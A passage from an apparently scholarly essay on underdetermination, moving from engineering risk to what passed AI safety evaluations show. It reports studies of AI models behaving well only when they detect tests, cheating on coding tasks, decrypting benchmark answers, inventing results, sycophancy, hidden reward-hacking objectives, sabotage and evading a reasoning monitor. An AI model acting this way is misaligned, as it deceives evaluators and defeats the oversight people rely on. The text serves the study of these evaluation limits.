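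Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright think Douglas should take her argument further. Douglas says that scientists must correct an empirically inadequate theory as quickly as possible. But if the harm an error would do affects how much evidence we need, the cost of continued research should matter too. When a flawed theory already solves the problem at hand, it may be better to spend the money on something else. This seems right as long as people remember which problem the theory solves.

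### Rivals that no test can single out

The calculation assumed that either H or R was true. Now suppose the probability that both are false is 0.1, and H and R share the rest in the same ratio as before, so H has 0.63 and R has 0.27. Suppose also that any theory nobody has thought of would predict the same test result as H.

With L at 1,000, the test is still worth 5. If it eliminates R, the probability of H rises to 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.863, and the catch-all has the remaining 0.137. If acting on H when the catch-all is true would also mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is still about 137. Nobody can design another test to distinguish H from the unconceived rival, because nobody knows what the rival predicts. Varied trials might happen to reveal that something is wrong, but nobody can choose them with that rival in mind.

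To reduce the damage a mistaken theory would do, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright recommend the ordinary precautions of people who build things, such as relying on a theory where long experience shows it works, making prototypes, building things stronger than the theory requires, and having a safety net. They consider this safer than trusting whatever follows from a well-confirmed theory, and morally required when lives are at stake.

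Suppose, for example, that people first use H on a small scale, where the most they can lose is 50. The delay costs 10. If H is false, there is an 80 percent chance that they will notice something wrong during the trial and stop. Otherwise they will go on to lose the full 1,000. The expected loss is now

> 10 + 0.137 × [(0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 1,000)] ≈ 43,

instead of 137. H is no more probable than it was when the trial began. The improvement comes from limiting the early use of H, watching for surprises, and being able to turn back. Each of these depends on the others. There is little point in watching for trouble if nobody can stop when it appears, and being able to stop is no use if nobody notices the trouble in time.

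People can use this approach even if they disagree about the probability of the catch-all. If that probability is *c*, the expected loss is 1,000*c* for full use of H and 10 + 240*c* for starting with a trial. The trial is better when *c* is above about 0.013, so someone who puts *c* at 0.05 and someone who puts it at 0.4 should both want the trial.

The weak point is the 80 percent figure, which rests on the assumption that if H is false in a way that matters, the trial will probably show it. But a small trial in summer will not reveal that valves jam in the cold, and a drug may have side effects that take twenty years to appear. The trial must therefore resemble later use as closely as possible, and people need to keep watching for problems after it ends.

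### Optimists and pessimists about unconceived rivals

Evidentialists hold that people's confidence that no serious rival remains should match their present evidence, whereas Ruhmkorff's voluntarism permits both optimism and pessimism. He argues in part that requiring all scientists to be instrumentalists would reduce motivation and force them to make the effort of treating their theories as useful fictions. A mystic who has concluded that separate objects are an illusion would still do better to think of a snowball as real when ducking it. Similarly, some scientists may work better if they always believe their theories than if they keep reminding themselves that the theories are probably false. Ruhmkorff also suspects that people who keep solving problems with a theory naturally become more confident in it, and that resisting this would take effort they could put into research.

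He considers the objection that people can work well with ideas they don't believe. Literary scholars, for example, make progress in interpreting a novel without thinking it really happened. He answers that they already know the novel is fiction, whereas scientists are trying to find out whether their theories are true. A scholar who found what looked like a memoir would be distracted by the question of whether someone had made it up.

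This is speculation about psychology, and Ruhmkorff himself calls for studies of how agnosticism affects scientists' work. Even if he is right about the benefits, they may not be the right kind of reason for belief. Dellsén imagines that someone will murder your best friend unless you believe that the Earth is flat. You would have an excellent reason to make yourself believe it, but in a sense you would still have failed as a believer. He compares this to moving a bishop straight along the board because someone has threatened you, which may be the right thing to do but is still not a legal move in chess.

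The evidentialist seems to have the stronger argument here, mainly because acceptance can provide many of the same benefits as belief. A scientist can devote her career to a theory, think in its terms and defend it against critics without giving it a higher probability than the evidence supports. Perhaps some people can't work like that, but that doesn't make the theory more probable.

Ruhmkorff's case is stronger where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the catch-all. An evidentialist then has no basis for insisting on 0.4 instead of 0.05. She could say people should suspend judgement over the whole range, but Ruhmkorff counts a wide range as one of the attitudes voluntarism permits, so the two views may differ little in practice.

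The optimist and the pessimist can reach different decisions about whether to use H at all. In the example above, the expected loss with a trial is 22 for the optimist, who puts *c* at 0.05, and 106 for the pessimist, who puts it at 0.4. If the project is worth 60 before counting these losses, the optimist should go ahead and the pessimist should not. Neither has made a mistake about the evidence. If they will bear the loss themselves, it seems reasonable to let each of them decide. It is less reasonable for the optimist to impose the risk on other people, because the fact that optimism helps her work doesn't give them a reason to share it.

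### When satisficing acceptance is defensible

It can therefore be reasonable to accept a hypothesis because it has passed a test, even though a rival predicts the same result, if the following conditions hold:

1. People accept the hypothesis for a stated purpose, and the test resembled the conditions in which they will use it.
2. The known rivals agree with it about whatever matters for that purpose, or finding out which is right would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake.
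3. The expected loss is tolerable even on a fairly pessimistic view of unconceived rivals. If it would otherwise be too high, people limit their use of the hypothesis, look for signs of trouble and can stop when they find them.
4. Nobody treats the decision to accept the hypothesis as further evidence for it, or extends it to a new purpose without asking these questions again.

Astronomers' use of Newton's mechanics met these conditions for most purposes. When they extended it to the details of Mercury's orbit, they wrongly inferred a planet, Vulcan, and searched for it. The mistake did little harm, because they were comparing the theory with careful observations and could give up the search.

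The conditions are much harder to meet when a mistake would be enormous and irreversible. Before the Manhattan Project scientists detonated the first atomic bomb, they had to accept that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered how probable they had required this to be. They could not have stopped such a reaction, so neither watching for surprises nor planning to turn back would have helped. In a case like that, people need evidence that makes the hypothesis extremely probable, which is more than they would need merely to believe it.

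## What a passed evaluation shows about an AI system's safety

A safety evaluation is a test in which people give an AI system tasks and record whether it does anything harmful. In some evaluations, testers ask for help with a dangerous project and check whether the system refuses. In others, they place it in a simulated office with access to files and software, and check whether it breaks rules or makes false claims about its work. Developers run thousands of these tests before they release a *large language model*, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can hold conversations and carry out tasks on a computer.

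If the system behaves well throughout, at least three hypotheses account for the pass:

1. The system is *robust*. It behaves safely wherever people will use it.
2. The system is *test-dependent*. It behaves well only where it detects signs of testing.
3. The system is *brittle*. It behaves well on inputs like the tested ones and unpredictably on others.

People have already thought of the test-dependent and brittle hypotheses, so the problem is first of all ordinary contrastive underdetermination. Evaluators can look for a test on which a known rival hypothesis predicts a different result, as Foucault did.

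Santos-Grueiro (2026) illustrates the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* with a simulated world in which an agent must cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails line the bridge over the lava, but in real use the guardrails appear only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without them. A brittle agent steers by the guardrails and goes wrong when they are missing. A test-dependent agent takes a shortcut through the lava whenever it sees no guardrails. All three cross safely in all 1,000 test layouts.

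Leaving aside the catch-all, suppose that before testing, evaluators give the robust hypothesis a probability of 0.5, the brittle one 0.2 and the test-dependent one 0.1. The remaining 0.2 goes to the hypothesis that the system is openly unsafe and would certainly fail. After a pass, the first three probabilities rise to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The pass is good news because it rules out the openly unsafe hypothesis. But the robust hypothesis is still only five times as probable as the test-dependent one, and passing another thousand tests of the same kind would not change that ratio.

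### A theorem about what behaviour can show

Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this point, using four definitions:

- An *evaluation regime* is a fixed testing procedure, such as a benchmark. It lets evaluators observe only a finite set of *histories*, which are sequences of inputs and responses.
- An *alignment hypothesis* specifies how the system would behave in every possible history, including those nobody will ever try.
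- A system shows *evaluation awareness* if its responses depend on a signal Z that carries some information about the evaluation regime.
- The *indistinguishability set* of a hypothesis contains every hypothesis that gives the same probabilities to everything the evaluators might observe.

An evaluation regime can verify a hypothesis only if it can distinguish that hypothesis from every other. An evaluation-aware system responds to a signal that is more common in tests than elsewhere, such as an odd phrase or a suspiciously tidy set of files. The system need not represent the fact that it is being tested, so an agent that merely steers by guardrails also counts.

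The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe only behaviour, and only in a finite set of histories.
2. The possible hypotheses include some on which the system's responses depend on Z.
3. Two different hypotheses agree about every history the evaluators can observe, but disagree about others.

It follows that no test within the regime can show which of the two hypotheses is true. For any value of the signal, the probability of a history is the probability that the evaluators give those inputs, multiplied by the probability that the system gives those responses. Averaging over the possible values of the signal gives the overall probability:

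> P(history) = average over Z of [P(inputs) × P(responses, given the inputs and Z)].

The evaluators follow the same procedure whichever hypothesis is true, so the first factor is the same under both. The second factor is also the same, because the hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the evaluators can observe. Every history therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and so does every score calculated from the histories.

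The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from assumption 3. If the hypotheses match on everything the evaluators can see, the evaluators will not see a difference. The same is true of the engineer who tried her valves only at room temperature. The proof doesn't need assumption 2, since it would also work for a brittle system that responds only to its inputs. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because a system may respond differently to an input that evaluators have already tried, if that input arrives in real use without the signal. Trying more inputs then doesn't help unless the evaluators also remove the signal.

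Santos-Grueiro says that this is not a universal impossibility result. It also does not show how probable the rival is, since a rival with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the assumptions as well as one with a probability of a half.

Santos-Grueiro showed that test-dependent models can exist by building one from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. It complied perfectly when prompts contained explicit signs of evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when prompts only implied the same purpose. Because the model was built to behave this way, it is not evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models.

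### How far behaviour can change outside the test

A further result in the same paper is more useful in practice. Let R stand for whether the system is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely. Let *V* be the largest difference between the two settings in how often the system does any given kind of thing. Then

> *V* ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R), the *mutual information*, measures how much the signal reveals about which setting the system is in. The reasoning is that the setting can affect the system's actions only through what the system observes, so the actions cannot carry more information about the setting than the observations do.

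Suppose the signal is a single cue that points to the right setting a certain percentage of the time:

| How often the cue is right | Upper limit on the change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| 51 percent | 2 percentage points |
| 60 percent | 20 percentage points |
| 90 percent | 86 percentage points |

If a system refuses 99 percent of harmful requests in tests, and nothing it observes distinguishes tests from real use better than the 51 percent cue, it must refuse at least 97 percent in real use.

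This can resolve the underdetermination, but it is hard to do. Z includes everything the system can observe, including the task itself, so evaluators have to make their tests resemble real use in content as well as style, much as the engineer should have drawn her trials at random from the conditions of use. If they succeed, the limit applies to brittle systems as well as test-dependent ones. Even then, a change of 2 percentage points could triple the rate of harmful answers, from 1 percent to 3.

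### Equal scores and different behaviour elsewhere

Ordinary training often produces brittle systems. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same design and training data, and differed only in random details of the training. On the standard test, they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent. The copies had evidently learned different ways of doing the task, which the standard test could not reveal.

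In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much people can predict about a system's behaviour in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of its environment and chose whatever action this model rates best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the familiar environment.

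Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the two fifths of patients who have good blood pressure, A works for everyone and B works for half. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose?

For the two fifths whose blood pressure was already good, the answer is known. For the other three fifths, nobody has observed how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good, so the system's internal model might predict anything from no successes to complete success. Its overall estimates could therefore lie anywhere in these ranges:

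> A: from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1
>
> B: from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The ranges overlap, so the system might choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that both fit everything observed but lead to opposite treatment choices.

Prediction becomes possible if the new environment is more like the old one. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the original patients had good blood pressure. The lowest possible estimate for A is *p*, and the highest for B is 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Observers can be sure that the system won't choose B if

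> *p* > 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3.

With *p* at 0.9, A's estimate is at least 0.9 and B's is at most 0.55. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is exact. When it fails for every action, observers cannot rule out any action, however much data they collect in the familiar environment.

The system in this example does not deceive anyone or detect tests. It pursues the goal its designers gave it, and its internal model is perfect wherever anyone has checked. Real systems meet neither assumption fully, so they may be harder to predict than the theorem suggests. However, evaluators often know things about the new environment that the theorem leaves out, such as the fact that the second drug does not interact with A.

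Testing close variants of the same request is a way to look for brittleness that takes less work. The useful score is how often the system handles every variant correctly. If a system refuses a harmful request 97 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries five wordings has about a 14 percent chance of getting an answer. A developer who reports only the 97 percent makes the system look safer than it is against someone who keeps trying.

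### How much a large audit can detect

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a long report on its tests of each new model, called a *system card*. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which other AI models investigate a new model. They start from about 2,100 instructions and carry out about 4,100 investigations, most of which contain many conversations. The audit scores the results for dozens of kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving users or acting without required approval.

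An audit of this size can still miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model randomly does something seriously harmful in one in 10,000 investigations. The probability that 4,100 investigations would all miss it is 0.9999⁴¹⁰⁰, or about 0.66. Over ten million similar uses, it would happen about a thousand times. Anthropic says that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluation.

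A test-dependent system might also use the difference in scale to misbehave so rarely that no test is likely to catch it. To do this, it would need the ability to act at a very low rate, which evaluators can test for. Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless but distinctive action 1 percent of the time, and sampled it 4,000 times in each of several settings. It never took the action unless the prompt supplied something random or a procedure for producing randomness, so current models seem unable to use this strategy unaided. This finding makes the rival hypothesis less probable without requiring evaluators to observe the rare misbehavior, although a model hiding the ability would have produced the same result.

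### How often models recognise tests

A system can be test-dependent in the full sense only if it can tell tests from real use. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often a model's answers or written reasoning mention that it may be in a test. But these counts also depend on how often the model puts its suspicions into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that such comments were about 30 percent more frequent in that model than in its predecessor. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and to changes in how the model phrased them.

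Anthropic has therefore started to look inside its models as well. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. These are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) critiques the measurements for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for interpreting a model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant both that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made.

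| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 percent |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43 percent |

Mere recognition may be more common than this, because transcripts in which the model recognised a test without any visible effect received lower scores.

These figures are a reason to consider the test-dependent hypothesis, but they don't show that it is true. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. A model that recognised every test could still be safely judged by its test results if it behaved the same everywhere, a property cheema calls "evaluation invariance".

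The figures also lack a comparison with real use. If the same model also treated 43 percent of its ordinary conversations as tests, its suspicions would carry no information about whether it was being tested.

### What recognising a test does to behaviour

The obvious experiment is to vary the signs of testing while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a coding environment that offered the models a forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

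| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 percent | 53 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 percent | 7 percent |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often in the openly labelled test as in the unlabelled one. The test-dependent hypothesis predicts this difference, and the robust hypothesis does not. But the experiment covered one environment, took a couple of days, and used an extremely obvious sign. peralice calls the results very tentative.

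Other observations in the same post support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most environments of a benchmark designed to elicit cheating. But when an ordinary programming task happened to have exploitable flaws, it exploited them. An evaluator who had seen only the benchmark might have concluded that Anthropic had nearly solved the problem.

However, models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two studies. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert actions. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that the effect on Gemini, Google's language model, depended on what purpose the model thought the artificial scenario served. When Gemini treated the scenario as a puzzle or a game, it took more unethical actions,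 and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution.

A failed evaluation is therefore ambiguous too. To predict that a safe system will behave well in a test, evaluators need the auxiliary assumption that it will treat the test as it would a real situation. If it fails, the system may be unsafe, or that assumption may be false. Evaluators would be unwise to excuse failures for this reason very often, since a model that does harm whenever it believes a situation is unreal will sometimes mistake a real situation for an unreal one and do harm there.

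A test of ability can also fail when the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports on a benchmark that measures how well models find obscure facts on the web. In some cases the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the stored answers, so its score on those questions was not evidence of its skill at searching.

### Arvan's argument that nobody can establish alignment

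The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from underdetermination in *"Interpretability" and "alignment" are fool's errands* (2025). He argues that any observations that fit the hypothesis that a language model has learned to behave in an *aligned* way, in keeping with human values, also fit infinitely many hypotheses on which it is misaligned. Under each of these hypotheses, the model behaves well until some future time or condition, and badly afterwards. He concludes that no amount of evidence can reliably show that a model is aligned, and that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

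The argument draws on a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Goodman asked what justifies our expectation that emeralds first examined after that date will be green.

Arvan is right that the misaligned hypotheses exist, but similar hypotheses exist for everything else. For every hypothesis on which bread stays nourishing, there are infinitely many on which it becomes poisonous at some later time. If Arvan's argument worked, it would also show that bread is almost certainly about to become dangerous.

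Arvan's mistake is to infer the probability of the hypotheses from their number. Infinitely many hypotheses can have a small total probability. Suppose that someone gives a probability of 0.005 to the hypothesis that the model turns bad tomorrow, 0.0025 to the hypothesis that it turns bad the day after, and so on, halving the probability each day. These probabilities add up to only 0.01. Arvan would need a reason other than the number of hypotheses to give them most of the probability.

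The argument would also undermine Arvan's own recommendation. He says in his subtitle that the best anyone can hope for is to control misaligned models. Control relies on monitors, locks and switches that have worked so far, and for each of them there are infinitely many hypotheses under which it stops working tomorrow.

Most of the rival hypotheses Arvan raises are therefore the rigged kind that Mayo dismissed. For example, the hypothesis that a model will turn harmful on 14 March 2031 is not a serious rival, because nothing in ordinary training would make that date special. It could become serious if investigators learned that somebody had secretly trained the model to respond to the date.

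The test-dependent hypothesis is different because there is a reason training might produce such a system. Developers train models partly by grading their behaviour and reinforcing whatever earns a high grade. A model that behaves well only when it detects grading would earn the same grades as one that always behaves well, provided it detected the grading every time. Models do reason about graders during training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did so in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of one stage of its training, even though the prompts had not mentioned a grader. In training on honest and harmless behaviour, the rate was only about 5 percent by the end.

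The brittle hypothesis is serious because researchers have repeatedly trained brittle systems without trying to. So Arvan has a good argument against treating a passed evaluation as proof, but his evidence doesn't support the claim that misalignment is always more probable. People can investigate the serious rivals one at a time, and each investigation can change the probabilities.

### Evidence from inside the model

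Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only evidence from inputs and outputs. Two systems that give the same answers may arrive at them differently, so examining a system's internals might distinguish the robust hypothesis from the test-dependent one.

At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate activations into English. One copy of the model learns to write a description of an activation, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, which rewards the first copy for putting useful information into the description.

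Using this method, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic later applied the method to an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one scenario, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and recommending friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a "reward-model scoring example". The good behaviour fits both hypotheses, because a robust model might have noticed the test and acted as it would have anyway, and a test-dependent model might have behaved well because it noticed.

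A simple calculation shows how much such a reading could add. Suppose the robust hypothesis is five times as probable as the test-dependent one after a pass. Suppose also that evaluators find internal signs of a test affecting behaviour in 80 percent of test-dependent systems and 30 percent of robust ones. The new ratios would be

> no signs found: 5 × (0.7 / 0.2) = 17.5
>
> signs found: 5 × (0.3 / 0.8) ≈ 1.9.

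This evidence raises or lowers the ratio, which another thousand ordinary tests would not do. A better experiment would measure the effect directly by suppressing the system's internal representation of a test, rerunning the same scenario and checking whether the behaviour changed.

It is unclear where the 80 and 30 percent would come from. Interpreting internal evidence requires auxiliary assumptions, just as Duhem's physicists needed theories of their instruments. The most important assumption is that the descriptions are faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their training does not explicitly reward faithfulness. It rewards accurate reconstruction, which a partly wrong description could in principle help with.

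Evaluators can check this assumption when they know the answer by other means. In one session, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it had invented the runs, which was correct because it could not execute code in that session. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared their findings with the results of other techniques, and tried the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI investigators with the method did better at finding what was wrong than those without it.

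These checks give good reason to trust the method in similar cases. But a flaw that researchers plant may look different inside a model from one that arises by accident, and nobody has a collection of accidentally misaligned models on which to measure how often the method detects such flaws.

Even perfectly faithful descriptions would not remove the underdetermination. Santos-Grueiro's proof still holds if "everything the evaluators observe" includes activations, because two hypotheses can agree about every activation recorded during the tests and disagree about what happens elsewhere. How much this matters depends on the rival hypothesis. A system that behaves well because it has detected a test must somehow process the signs of the test, so there is evidence of that detection to find while the test is running. A system that misbehaves only when it meets some cue from real use may show nothing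 unusual until the cue appears. A brittle system may also show nothing unusual during the test, since its problem is that it never learned how to handle unfamiliar inputs.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but the model may be able to control it. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task during ordinary computer work without alerting an AI monitor that could read its reasoning. The model succeeded in about 13 percent of attempts with extended reasoning on and 22 percent with it off. Because it was following instructions, this is evidence of ability, not of a tendency to deceive. Still, innocent-looking reasoning from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of safety than the same reasoning from a model without it.

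Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. The company considers unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind "very unlikely", citing its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests. For the context-dependent kind, which includes test-dependence, it claims only that the expected harm is low. Anthropic is right to make the stronger claim about pervasive misalignment, because a system that misbehaved everywhere would probably have failed some of the tests. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

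## Deciding to deploy an AI system when some failures were not foreseen

Evaluators can check whether a system is brittle or test-dependent because they know that such systems are possible. A system may also fail in a way that nobody thought to look for. Work from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how, and how often, competent people miss a failure.

### An update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

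The update had generally looked good on OpenAI's standard question sets, which covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company had also run an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured it either. The company had to decide whether to act on the good test results or the testers' vague unease, and it launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

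OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it, so sycophancy was not an unconceived alternative. But they had no test that a sycophantic model would fail. The A/B test was likely to favor such a model, because people often like a model that agrees with them. Mayo would say that the update passed with almost no severity against the rival hypothesis that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI also suspects that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped cause the problem. If so, the company had partly trained the model to win the kind of approval that the A/B test then measured.

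The testers' unease was evidence that something was wrong, although it did not support any particular hypothesis. In Bayesian terms, it should have raised the probability of the catch-all. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches because of such impressions even when the measurements look good. That seems wise, but we cannot learn from one bad launch how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

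Petrova and Burden (2026) point out in *Pressure Reveals Character* that developers' own testers tend to favour the kinds of harm that the developers thought of over those that users might name. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, and models that did well on one kind tended to do well on others. If this pattern extends to kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed, a model's good results on the listed kinds are some evidence of how it will do on the unlisted ones. But this is only a tendency, and even the best model failed a tenth of the scenarios.

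### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that came much closer to being unconceived. They *fine-tuned* several language models, which means training an already trained model further, usually on a narrow task. The training data was about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and did not mention them.

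The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. Betley's group called this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the training examples presented as educational.

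People normally expect fine-tuning on a narrow task to change how a model performs that task "and little else" (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Before publishing, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones highly surprising.

Researchers have since found similar effects with other data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on financial material gave misaligned answers to 35 percent of unrelated prompts, and those fine-tuned on medical and sports material did so for 27 percent each.

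One explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about what sort of character would write it, and then acts like that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a small set of activation patterns that a model had before any fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

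That is good evidence about the mechanism in that model, but there are rival explanations. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless data expressing aesthetic or scatological preferences that gave misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the time, about as often as some models trained on malicious data. A wicked character in the training data therefore can't fully explain the misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recommends comparing each model with one trained on matching harmless data and counting different kinds of misbehaviour separately, since two models with the same overall rate may misbehave in different ways.

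The episode shows that a common procedure could have a large effect that hardly anyone had imagined. It does not show how many other such effects remain. It also gives some support to broad testing. Someone who tested the insecure-code model only on programming would have missed the wider problem, but someone who asked it ten of the selected questions would have seen at least one malicious answer with a probability of about

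> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

They would not have needed to suspect anything beforehand, just as the engineer did not need to list the ways her valve could fail. A behaviour that appears once in a million conversations is much harder to catch this way.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning partly predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Evaluators might eventually use this to decide where to look. But nobody would have thought to look for such a predictor before Betley's group found emergent misalignment.

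### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in 2025 by hiding a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. They taught the model about the biases of *reward models*, programs that grade answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and not to reveal this objective. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often.

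Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its training data and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and all three found the problem. The fourth could only send it prompts and read its answers, and did not find it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) conclude in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data. This matters for outside evaluators, who often can't see that data.

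Four teams are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes AI agents that can repeat it many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in only 13 percent of attempts, partly because agents fixated on early hypotheses. Combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42 percent.

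Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) present a larger successor in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of praising everything Anthropic's researchers do. An AI investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
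|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5 percent |
| Conversation and summaries of a standard automated audit | 30.9 percent |
| Conversation and the best additional tool | 58.0 percent |

The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all the tools was 51 percent for the easiest group and 22 percent for the hardest.

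Oddly, the summaries made the investigator slightly worse. One group of models had a hidden concern for animals, so strong that they withheld information from people who might harm animals. The investigator discovered this in 60 of 64 attempts with conversation alone, but in only 37 of 64 when it also had the summaries. It spent much of its effort checking suspicions the summaries had raised, such as self-preservation, and explored less. A list of known dangers can evidently make an investigator less likely to find a danger that isn't on the list.

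Sheshadri and colleagues say that it is easy to check a hypothesis about a model but hard to come up with the right one. In one case, the investigator had evidence pointing towards programming tests, but it asked generic questions about coding and never guessed that the model was cheating on those tests. Stanford similarly argues that Darwin failed to think of a relevant hypothesis.

People can also overlook evidence they already have. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic two harmless models and three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an automated audit of about 2,100 transcripts per model, he classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated audit alone flagged only one saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always recorded the sabotage, but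 the overall summaries and average scores obscured it among many lesser oddities. The test was easy because these saboteurs made no effort to conceal themselves.

Such experiments provide something that historians of science lack, a measured value of *s*, the sensitivity of a search. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance that the model still has the flaw is then

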